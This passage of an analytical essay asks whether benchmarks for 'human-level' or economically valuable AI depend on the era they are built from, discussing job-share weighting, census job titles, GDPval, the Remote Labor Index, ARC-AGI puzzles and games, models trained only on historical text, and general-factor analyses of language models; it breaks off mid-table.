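Suppose a machine can do 90% of farm tasks and 10% of all other tasks. In an economy where farming makes up 75% of work, it can do 70% of all work (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%). Where farming makes up 2%, it can do about 12% (0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10%). The table applies this calculation to Hicks's figures for the United States.

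| Year | Farm share of the labour force | Share of all work the invented machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 64% | 61% |
| 1880 | 43% | 44% |
| 1920 | 27% | 32% |
| 1960 | 10% | 18% |
| 2000 | 1.5% | 11% |

This machine would do most of the work in 1840 and less than half of it in 1880, without any change in the machine.

The weights depend on how work is counted as well as on the year. Farming employs about a quarter of the world's workers but produces only about 4% of the world's output, according to World Bank figures. The invented machine can do 30% of the world's work if every worker counts equally, but only 13% if work is weighted by market value. "Economically valuable" suggests weighting by value, which would make an hour of an American lawyer's time count for far more than an hour of a Malawian farmer's, but the charter doesn't specify. Nilsson's "fraction of these jobs" is equally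 ambiguous, and could even mean that each job title counts once, so that roofers' helpers count as much as cleaners, who are far more numerous.

### Jobs that weren't in the index in 1940

The basket also changes because people start doing new kinds of work. The best estimate, from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), is that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles the census had added since 1940.

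Autor and colleagues got this figure from the Census Bureau's index of about 35,000 occupational titles. Americans describe their occupation to the census in their own words, and clerks look up each description in the index. When clerks keep meeting a title that doesn't fit any entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers compared successive editions of the index and removed new titles that only reworded old ones, such as "software applications developer", because "software developer" was already there. The additions they kept include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and wind turbine technician (2010).

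The census doesn't report how many people have each title, so Autor and colleagues estimated it. If 40% of the titles within a broader occupation were new, they assumed that 40% of its workers had new titles. By this method, 74% of professionals were in new work in 2018, compared with 46% of production workers. The assumption is only roughly right, since in the full records of the 1940 census, occupations with more new titles had more workers in them, but the increase was less than proportional.

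A new job title also doesn't have to mean a new ability. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but people had been choosing wine for restaurant guests long before. Autor and colleagues point out that most new work adds specialised expertise to an existing activity, as when electricians learn to install solar panels, or turns a small niche such as nail care into a common job. Completely new activities, such as inventing aeroplanes, are rarer. Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as inventor of aeroplanes in the next one.

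A machine that could do every job of 1940 therefore wouldn't necessarily fail at 60% of the work of 2018. It might be able to wire a house and need only a short course on solar panels. The figure is good evidence that the list of jobs changes a lot within a lifetime, but much weaker evidence of how much a machine made for the old list would have to learn. It also counts only additions. The index can't show how many jobs have disappeared, because the Census Bureau doesn't systematically delete obsolete titles.

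### Why the target can retreat

Automation can change the weights by making things cheaper. Suppose people spend $50 of every $100 on food. Machines then take over farming and cut the price of food by 90%. If people buy twice as much food, they spend $10 on it and have $90 left for everything else. The machines' success in cutting the price has reduced food's share of spending from half to a tenth, so their work counts for less on a benchmark weighted by value.

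This happens only if people don't buy much more of the cheaper product. Power looms are an exception. The economist James Bessen estimated that machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew because cloth became cheaper and people bought so much more of it. Demand for food is more limited, since nobody can eat ten times as much.

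New tasks can also make the target retreat. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work Autor and colleagues build on, modelled this in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They put tasks in order from the oldest to the newest and assume that the economy always uses a range of the same width. If the newest task is number *N*, the oldest still in use is number *N* − 1, with a continuous range of tasks between them. Machines can do everything up to task *I*, so

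share of tasks machines can do = *I* − (*N* − 1)

If *N* is 10 and *I* is 9.6, machines can do 60% of tasks. If engineers then raise *I* to 9.8 while other inventions raise *N* to 10.2, machines can do more tasks than before, but their share is still 60%. In this model, automation also makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which gives companies a reason to invent new tasks for people. The race can therefore continue indefinitely, though this isn't guaranteed.

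Autor and colleagues tested part of this idea with American patents. They classed a patent as automation if its text resembled a description of what workers do, as when an automatic mail-processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers. They classed it as augmentation if the text resembled a description of what workers produce, as when a method of strengthening fingernails matched the work of nail technicians. New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents didn't predict new titles, and they reduced employment. The results were similar when the researchers used only breakthroughs from two decades earlier, which makes it more likely that the inventions caused the changes.

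The inventions that create new work (augmentation) are mostly different from the ones that replace workers (automation), though both tend to affect the same occupations. Automation might still create work elsewhere in the economy, where a comparison between occupations wouldn't detect it. Autor and colleagues also found signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more since 1980 than it did before, while augmentation hasn't increased demand any more than it used to. If that continues, machines could get closer to meeting a benchmark based on current work, even though that work keeps changing.

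The weights can also shift within a single job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect that once AI systems carry out tasks well, workers will spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking. "Programmer" would stay on the list of jobs, but a machine that could do what programmers did in 2020 would do a smaller part of the job.

Basing the test on a fixed list of jobs from an old economy stops the benchmark from moving as work is automated, but it makes the test too easy. Farming employed 64 of every 100 American workers in 1840 and fewer than two in 2000, yet the country still exports food. Tractors, combine harvesters, fertilisers and better seeds have taken over most of the work of 1840. Nobody calls a combine harvester human-level. Most need a driver, so they also fail OpenAI's requirement of high autonomy, and even a driverless one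 could only harvest. Special-purpose machines could in principle pass a test based on an old economy one job at a time, without anything that people would call general intelligence.

### Could a machine keep up with new jobs?

Workers could no longer escape automation by moving to new jobs if a machine could learn those jobs as soon as somebody invented them. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Remote Labor Index*, a test of AI systems on freelance projects, by comparing AI with the electronic calculator. The calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do their next jobs because it lacked their general mental skills. An AI that could do all current remote work would probably have many of those skills, so it could take over new jobs as they arose.

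In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assign every task a complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computation a machine needs to do it. In their model, at any date machines can do all tasks below some level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The long-run outcome depends on whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit.

If the complexity of the work people can do has a limit, machines reach it in finite time, and from then on they can do everything that people do, including any job people might invent later. Korinek and Suh expect a limit because the human brain can perform only a finite amount of computation. If there is no limit, some work always remains beyond the machines. For example, imaginary work could be distributed so that half has a complexity above 2, a quarter above 4, an eighth above 8, and so on without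 end. If the maximum complexity a machine can handle starts at 2 and doubles each year, the machine can do 50% of this work, then 75%, then 87.5%, but never all of it.

This makes the choice between "most" and "every" important. In the example without a limit, the machine can do more than half of the work after the first year, so it would meet a definition that requires most work, such as OpenAI's, but it would never meet one that requires every task, such as the one in the AI Impacts surveys. But the result for "most" depends on the mix of work staying the same. If people move into more complex tasks as machines take over the simpler ones, the capability needed to do half of the work can also keep rising, unless there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be.

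The models don't predict when any of this will happen. The baseline scenario in Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reaches full automation within 20 years, in line with the upper end of AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate for AGI, but that timing follows from assumptions about complexity and progress. Other scenarios in the same model give very different results.

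The argument about brains supports a limit on the mental difficulty of work. But people can keep a job for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a law that requires a human judge. Learning also takes time. Suppose people can learn a new job in a month, while a machine needs a year's worth of recorded examples. The machine would eventually learn every job, but there would always be new ones that only people could do. This would hardly affect the machine's score if new jobs appeared slowly, but it might matter a lot in an economy that changed quickly.

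Mazeika and colleagues require that the AI succeed "without overfitting", meaning without being fitted so closely to the tested jobs that it fails at others. Overfitting is hard to detect with a test made up of current jobs. Nilsson seems to have seen this difficulty in 2005, since he argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of the jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each.

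### What two current benchmarks include

Two benchmarks are now designed to measure how much paid work AI can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, including editors, estate agents, social workers and shipping clerks. They come from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of American GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations that earned the most in total and in which at least 60% of tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's output with a human expert's without being told which was which.

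The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on past projects bought from freelancers, mostly found through the online marketplace Upwork. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. Because freelancers and clients on Upwork come from many countries, the projects don't represent any national economy.

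| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of work | 44 mostly digital occupations | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including design, architecture, video and audio |
| Place | United States | Online freelance market, no single country |
| Date of the work | Occupations chosen with 2024 data | Mostly the five years before 2025, where the date is known |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, averaging 7 hours | 240 projects, averaging 29 hours |
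| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later high score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports the later GDPval score, so the company was reporting on its own model and its own benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the later Remote Labor Index score. Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 464* (2026), gives 16.1% for the same result. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Fable 5.

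GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human expert on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects, so it passed the halfway mark on just one of these two measures of economically valuable work. Part of the gap comes from test design, because the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long and the two tests give evaluators different instructions. The mix of work also matters. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, which suits current AI systems, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual work, because evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result.

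The result changes again with a more varied set of tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, the leading system, Gemini 4 Carbon, completes 45.9%.

Even within the Remote Labor Index, results depend on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by price. When Mazeika and colleagues launched it, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but clients had paid freelancers $858 for the projects Grok completed and $1,280 for those Sonnet completed. Manus completed the most projects, at 2.5%, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value of $143,991.

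Mazeika and colleagues also apply the idea of a price index directly. They calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of completing the whole set of projects when a client uses the cheapest method that works:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost with the cheapest successful method ÷ total cost with human freelancers)

Suppose a set has two projects, for which freelancers charge $200 and $600. If an AI can do the first for $20 but fails at the second, the total cost falls from $800 to $620, and autoflation is 22.5%. Like a Laspeyres index, autoflation uses a fixed basket, so new kinds of work can't make it fall. But a fixed set will also look less and less like the work freelancers sell, especially if clients stop paying people for whatever AI can do.

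A fixed list of tasks can also become easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if those months were still to come. An AI with web access can now look up what happened. They also warn that high scores wouldn't mean AI can replace whole professions. Both benchmarks give the AI complete instructions for one isolated task, whereas many workers have to find out what their client or manager wants and ask questions as they work.

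### Work outside the basket

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out physical labour. GDPval's occupations include concierges and recreation workers, but an AI can score well on their tasks without being able to carry a suitcase or referee a football match. Both benchmarks also exclude work that requires interacting with other people during the task, which is most of what a tutor or a project manager does.

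Unpaid work is also missing. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated in 2018 that people spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care and housework, equivalent to two billion people working full-time. GDP includes childcare by a paid nursery worker but not by a parent at home. If more parents start paying for childcare, it gains weight in a basket based on GDP, even though children need the same care and nobody's abilities have changed.

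The ILO definition that Our World in Data uses for its modern farm figures counts people as employed only if they work "for pay or profit", and Nilsson also wrote about tasks that people perform for pay. Taken literally, this criterion would leave out much of the economically valuable work done in America in 1800, because enslaved people did that work and others received its value. They made up more than a quarter of the labour force, according to estimates by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott.

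Subsistence farming raises the same problem. Under the standard labour statisticians adopted in 2013, people who grow food mainly for their own household count as working but not as employed. If the farmer of 1300 and his family ate most of what they grew, a modern labour survey wouldn't count him as employed.

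## Does measuring the ability to learn remove the dependence on era?

The strongest argument for a stable human-level benchmark is that people of different eras differ a lot in what they know but very little in what they could learn. If "human-level" refers to the ability to learn, the farmer of 1300 meets the standard, as does nearly everyone who has ever lived.

To apply this standard to machines, researchers have to measure learning separately from knowledge. François Chollet, who argued that most human intelligence lies in our civilisation, has made the best-known attempt.

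### Skill as a poor sign of intelligence

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and could presumably learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same conclusion because, as *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out, programmers can give a program as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice.

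He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it already has, plus some practice, into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, its score on one task is

score = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks we value more.

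Chollet measures the terms by the length of computer programs. Priors are the useful information a learner has before it starts. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, but a program that can reuse anything already in the learner needs only 800 more bits. The learner's priors are then 0.2. Experience is the useful new information the learner receives during practice. If a slow learner needs the same lesson five times, the lesson counts five times. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond what practice required. It is zero if the simplest program that handles the practice examples also passes the test.

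Suppose the farmer and a modern school-leaver reach the same skill, 1, at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The school-leaver starts with priors of 0.4 and needs experience of 0.3, while the farmer starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.6. Priors and experience add up to 0.7 for each of them, so both score 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. The formula corrects for the farmer's lack of schooling, as a benchmark independent of era should.

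Nobody can calculate these scores for real people. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and we can't read a person's priors from their brain. Chollet accepts that it would be impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

Chollet's definition of intelligence also leaves some choices that depend on the era. Somebody has to decide which tasks count and how much each is worth, and Chollet calls these values subjective. He also suggests comparing how efficiently people and machines reach the skill of a human expert, but that skill changes over time. An expert physician in 1300 treated fevers by bloodletting, so a machine would need to learn far less to match him than to match a physician today.

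*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue written in reply to Chollet, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it.

### Puzzles without words

Chollet tried to equalise priors by using puzzles that depend only on what people know from infancy. He relied on the theory of Core Knowledge, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that humans have inborn expectations about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. For example, a baby expects a ball that rolls behind a screen to keep existing.

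His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle typically shows about three pairs of grids, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things, and each has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

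Chollet wrote that a typical person could solve most of the puzzles, but he had very little evidence for this in 2019. Three people with high IQs had tried them, and each puzzle had been solved by at least one of them. He listed the lack of large human studies among the test's weaknesses, along with uncertainty about which knowledge is inborn.

A more serious difficulty is that ARC resembles Raven's matrices, as Chollet says, and the Flynn effect was especially large on such puzzles. The average person in 1925 would therefore probably have solved fewer ARC puzzles than the average person today.

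Chollet's puzzles resisted machines for a long time, with scores below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests. AI systems then improved quickly on ARC-AGI-1 and a harder version, but perhaps partly through practice. The training data of Google's Gemini 3 evidently included ARC material. While solving puzzles written as numbers, the model correctly named the colour that ARC assigns to each number, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

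### Which human did Astra beat?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaced the grid puzzles with simple video games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, which get harder. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

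The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, including those spent exploring:

score for a level = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the machine takes)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them completed every level. Many games had six or more solvers. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it, and does not require any one person to have solved them all.

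The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose five of ten players complete a level, in 20, 25, 40, 60 and 90 actions, and the other five give up. The baseline is 40, the result of the third-best player out of ten. A machine that takes 30 actions gets full marks, but it would get 44% if it were measured against the best player. The median for all ten players is undefined, because half of them never finished.

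The same rule can therefore set very different standards. The baseline is the second-best of the ten people if only two complete a level, but about the sixth-best if all ten do. Players can't skip levels, so fewer people reach the later ones, which also count for more in the score. A typical member of the public would score well below 100% over the whole benchmark.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize describes this as beating "the median tested human", but the result is stronger than that phrase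 suggests, because the median is of only those who finished.

The harness affects the score because it determines what information a model retains. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves Astra's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness.

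OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports of Astra's launch still compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so part of the difference was due to memory.

Human players remember what they thought a minute ago, which is a reason to compare them with the adapter score. But ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. People still cost much less. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

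Even the higher score doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's sense. His formula divides by priors as well as experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions within the game. Astra had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before its first move. The human players also had relevant experience, since they lived in San Francisco in the 2020s and most had presumably used screens for years. The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", but one game gives the player three lives, an idea familiar from video games. The farmer would first have to learn that pressing a key can move a shape on a screen.

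ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games are narrow and have fixed rules and goals. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with many other proposed tests and concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

### Inventing everything from nothing

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, sets a much higher standard for learning. He thinks AGI is about being able to work out how to do things one doesn't know how to do, and his main example is human history. People began without language, science or industry and developed all three without outside teaching. Language models, by contrast, learn from text people have already written. Byrnes expects a true AGI to be capable of what humanity did, so that a large group of AGIs, cut off from human knowledge, could eventually build its own science and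 technology.

This standard is attractive because the machines start with no knowledge from any century, so the test doesn't favour the knowledge of 2026 over that of 1300.

If a machine has to invent language, science and industry alone to count as human-level, no human qualifies, because no individual has ever done this. Populations did it over hundreds of thousands of years. Even language seems to need a group. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language usually invent gestures to use with their families, but these fall well short of a full language. When Nicaragua brought deaf children together in new schools from the late 1970s, the pupils began to share their gestures, and younger pupils turned them into a language with a regular grammar.

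Byrnes could reply that he is comparing a population of machines with a population of people. An individual person would then count as generally intelligent because many people like her, given enough time, could build a civilisation. This answers the objection but changes what the benchmark measures, because the result would depend on the group's size, how long it has and its living conditions. An observer who watched humans from 100,000 to 50,000 years ago would have seen no farming, writing or science, and might have concluded that they lacked general intelligence.

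The same dispute arises over any definition that requires a machine to do whatever any human can do. It would have to match the best mathematician, the best novelist and the best chess player at once, which no person can. Supporters of these definitions argue that exceptional people make most world-changing discoveries, so a machine with ordinary ability wouldn't have the effects that made people care about AGI. That is a good reason to watch for the higher level, but "human-level" is a misleading name for a standard that almost no human meets.

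A possible compromise is to compare a machine with the median person after a month of training in each task. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but most could learn to play a reasonable game in a month. The farmer could too, since chess doesn't require reading. He couldn't learn to draft contracts in a month because he would have to learn to read first, whereas a modern adult has already spent years at school before the month begins. With ten years of training, the farmer could catch up on most of what he had missed, but few researchers could run a test that long.

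### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can train the same language model architecture on text from different eras, which is somewhat like raising the same child in both 1930 and 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training talkie-1930 on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. The model has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text contained 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on text from today's web.

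The twins performed similarly on basic tests of language and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on average, especially on tests of knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, the gap shrank by about half.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same twins on questions about 1831 to 1930, with answers taken from writing of the time. Here talkie did better, getting 44.0% of the knowledge and reasoning questions right against 34.1% for its modern twin, and scoring 39.5% against 18.2% at filling in missing phrases and sentences. The two models learn in exactly the same way, so which one looks more capable depends on the era of the test.

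Wording alone can have a large effect. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and other models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They first removed scenes that depended on modern life, then had an AI system rewrite some of the rest in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

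| Model | Text it learned from | Correct, modern wording | Correct, old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie-1930 | Up to 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-4B was 15 percentage points ahead of talkie with modern wording, but less than two points ahead with old wording. The comparison is imperfect because the rewritten questions were only a subset of the modern ones, but both modern models did worse on them and TypewriterLM did better. Measurement invariance seems to fail between these models, as it did between generations of people who took the same IQ test.

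### Can a model from 1930 write software?

Programming seems to be a better test of learning, since digital computers didn't exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues took pairs of models, one trained on old text and one on modern text, showed them a few short Python programs, and asked them to write others. The models had a hundred attempts at each problem.

The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though larger models did slightly better than smaller ones. All their correct answers were either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests some grasp of inverse operations.

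This result doesn't show that a mind formed in 1930 learns more slowly. The modern models were trained on a lot of code, so they mostly drew on that training, while talkie had to learn from a few examples. A fairer test would teach talkie and a modern model a programming language that neither had seen, though the modern model would still have learned in training what programs are for. Testing people raises a similar difficulty, because someone who already knows three languages usually finds a fourth easier to learn.

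The models' predictions also reflect when their knowledge ends. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the probabilities stopped falling. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern around each model's cutoff for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, whereas a modern model assigned about the same probability to descriptions of events from every period.

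### What the old-text models leave mixed together

The texts used to train a pair of twins differ in more than era, so comparing the twins doesn't fully separate how a model learns from the era of the text it has read. Old books have to be scanned, and scanning software makes many mistakes. In one experiment, models trained on ordinary scans learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people, and simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain some of talkie's remaining disadvantage.

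Modern knowledge also gets into these models. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing talkie*, a note on his software blog, that the chat version is even less purely a product of 1930, because its makers used Anthropic's Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building the sample answers for their model, TypewriterLM, only from words in old documents, but it still gave a few answers about events after 1913.

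The largest difference between talkie and a real person of 1930 is that talkie has learned only from text. It has never cooked a meal, looked after a child or held a job. Most people in history also left no writing, so a model trained on every surviving page from 1300 would learn much more about monks and lawyers than about farmers. Underwood and colleagues warn that a model of old texts may not be a model of the minds of the people who wrote them.

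Talkie also doesn't learn efficiently by human standards. Children encounter roughly 100 million words by their early teens, and Talkie's training text was about two thousand times as long.

### Einstein with a 1911 library

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test with old text. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

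Unlike most definitions of AGI, this test specifies a date, and passing it would be strong evidence that a model can go beyond what it has read. But almost everyone alive in 1911 would have failed it, including nearly all the physicists who had read the same papers as Einstein, so a model that failed could still be as capable as an ordinary physicist.

The choice of 1911 also gives the model a head start. Einstein had already published his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight, though his figure was half the correct one. He needed several more years, and help with the mathematics from Marcel Grossmann, to complete general relativity.

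A single misdated journal could ruin the experiment. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that had started before 1913. The library records gave the year a series began, so later volumes got into the training data. The same error could let in Einstein's full account of general relativity, which he published in 1916 in *Annalen der Physik*, a journal founded in the 1790s.

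### School also teaches people how to learn

The evidence supports a stable human capacity to learn, if that capacity means what a newborn could learn with the right upbringing. A benchmark based on it would rate the farmer and a modern graduate almost equally. To apply it fully, researchers would have to raise people from birth under the same conditions and wait about twenty years. They would also have to decide how to count a machine's training. If training is a form of experience, language models learn far less efficiently than children. If it is more like evolution, which gave children their inborn abilities, machines compare better. Chollet's account of evolution counts against the second view, because he argues that genes can carry only a little information about the world, and only about features that stay the same for a very long time.

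Researchers can measure how quickly an adult or older child learns something unfamiliar over an hour or two, but the result depends on the era. The unschooled Kunene children in Kroupin's study would probably look like slower learners on such a test than their schooled neighbours. School gives people practice at following arbitrary rules and working out what a tester wants, and both help them learn unfamiliar tasks.

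ARC-AGI-3 would probably not show a change of this kind. If the foundation had tested its games on people in 1926, fewer of them might have finished, but the baseline would still have come only from those who did. The foundation would have dropped games that fewer than two in ten people could solve, leaving fewer and easier games in the benchmark. Humans would still have been able to solve 100% of them, just as the average IQ is 100 in every generation.

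## Can a scale built on human populations be used for machines?

An IQ test takes an hour or two and covers very few of the things people do, but it predicts fairly well how someone will do at school and in many jobs. It works because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation between people on a set of tests, and that versions of it calculated from quite different sets of tests agree almost perfectly.

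Examiners also assume that test-takers have abilities the test doesn't measure. Almost anyone who can define "reluctant" can also recognise a friend, find the way home and remember breakfast, because test-takers have similar brains and bodies and grew up among other people. In rare cases, though, a person can score well despite a severe impairment that the test doesn't detect. After a surgeon removed parts of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories for the rest of his life. Two years later, he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average.

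Engineers can give a machine one ability without the others, which is why Chollet doesn't count a program's skill at chess as evidence of intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could only play chess. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, suggests that the real winner was the team who built Deep Blue. Measurement invariance could therefore fail more badly between people and machines than between two generations of people.

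Language models are much less specialised than Deep Blue, though, and their abilities might go together as people's do.

### A general factor in machines

Krakauer treated 39 language models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, as if they were people taking a set of 14 tests. The statistical method looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between test-takers. With two tests whose scores have a correlation of *r*, where *r* is zero or more, this sum accounts for

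share of variation = (1 + *r*) ÷ 2

If the tests are unrelated, the share is 50%. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 90%.

Eight benchmarks had enough results to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. On five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among the 19 models with complete results. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had found that one factor accounted for about 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They called the factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence" because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

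A stronger general factor than the human one doesn't make these models more general than people. Companies design each model to improve on the last, so recent models tend to be better than early ones across many tasks. In a sample of cars from 1950 to 2020, safety, comfort and reliability would also rise together, because car makers improved all three. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Much of what remains could come from training. The models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies tune them against the same benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies showing that many abilities of AI systems rise together with the amount of computation used in training.

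The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the share of variation in models' scores that the general factor accounts for. On four benchmarks, that share was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. By then, companies had begun to sell models that reason at length before answering, which helps most with hard mathematics and science. The later figure comes from just four models, so one factor has to account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are, and a single unusual model can change the result a great deal. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm the change.

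Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialised abilities, because most of the correlations between the five benchmarks became negative once he removed it. This is mostly an effect of the arithmetic. All five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation between the five tests to be about −0.25. His average was −0.24. The better evidence for specialisation is that hard mathematics and graduate-level science still had a positive correlation of 0.59 after he removed the factor, though this comes from only 19 models.

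A general factor describes only how models differ on the tests they took. If every model in the sample lacks an ability, or no benchmark tests it, its absence has no effect on the factor.

### Full marks in mathematics and none in memory

Such absences are easier to see in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. They took its ten areas from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Most individual intelligence tests in clinical use now follow the theory in some form. For each area, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tasks from tests of people, added some from AI research, and gave marks out of ten.

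| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
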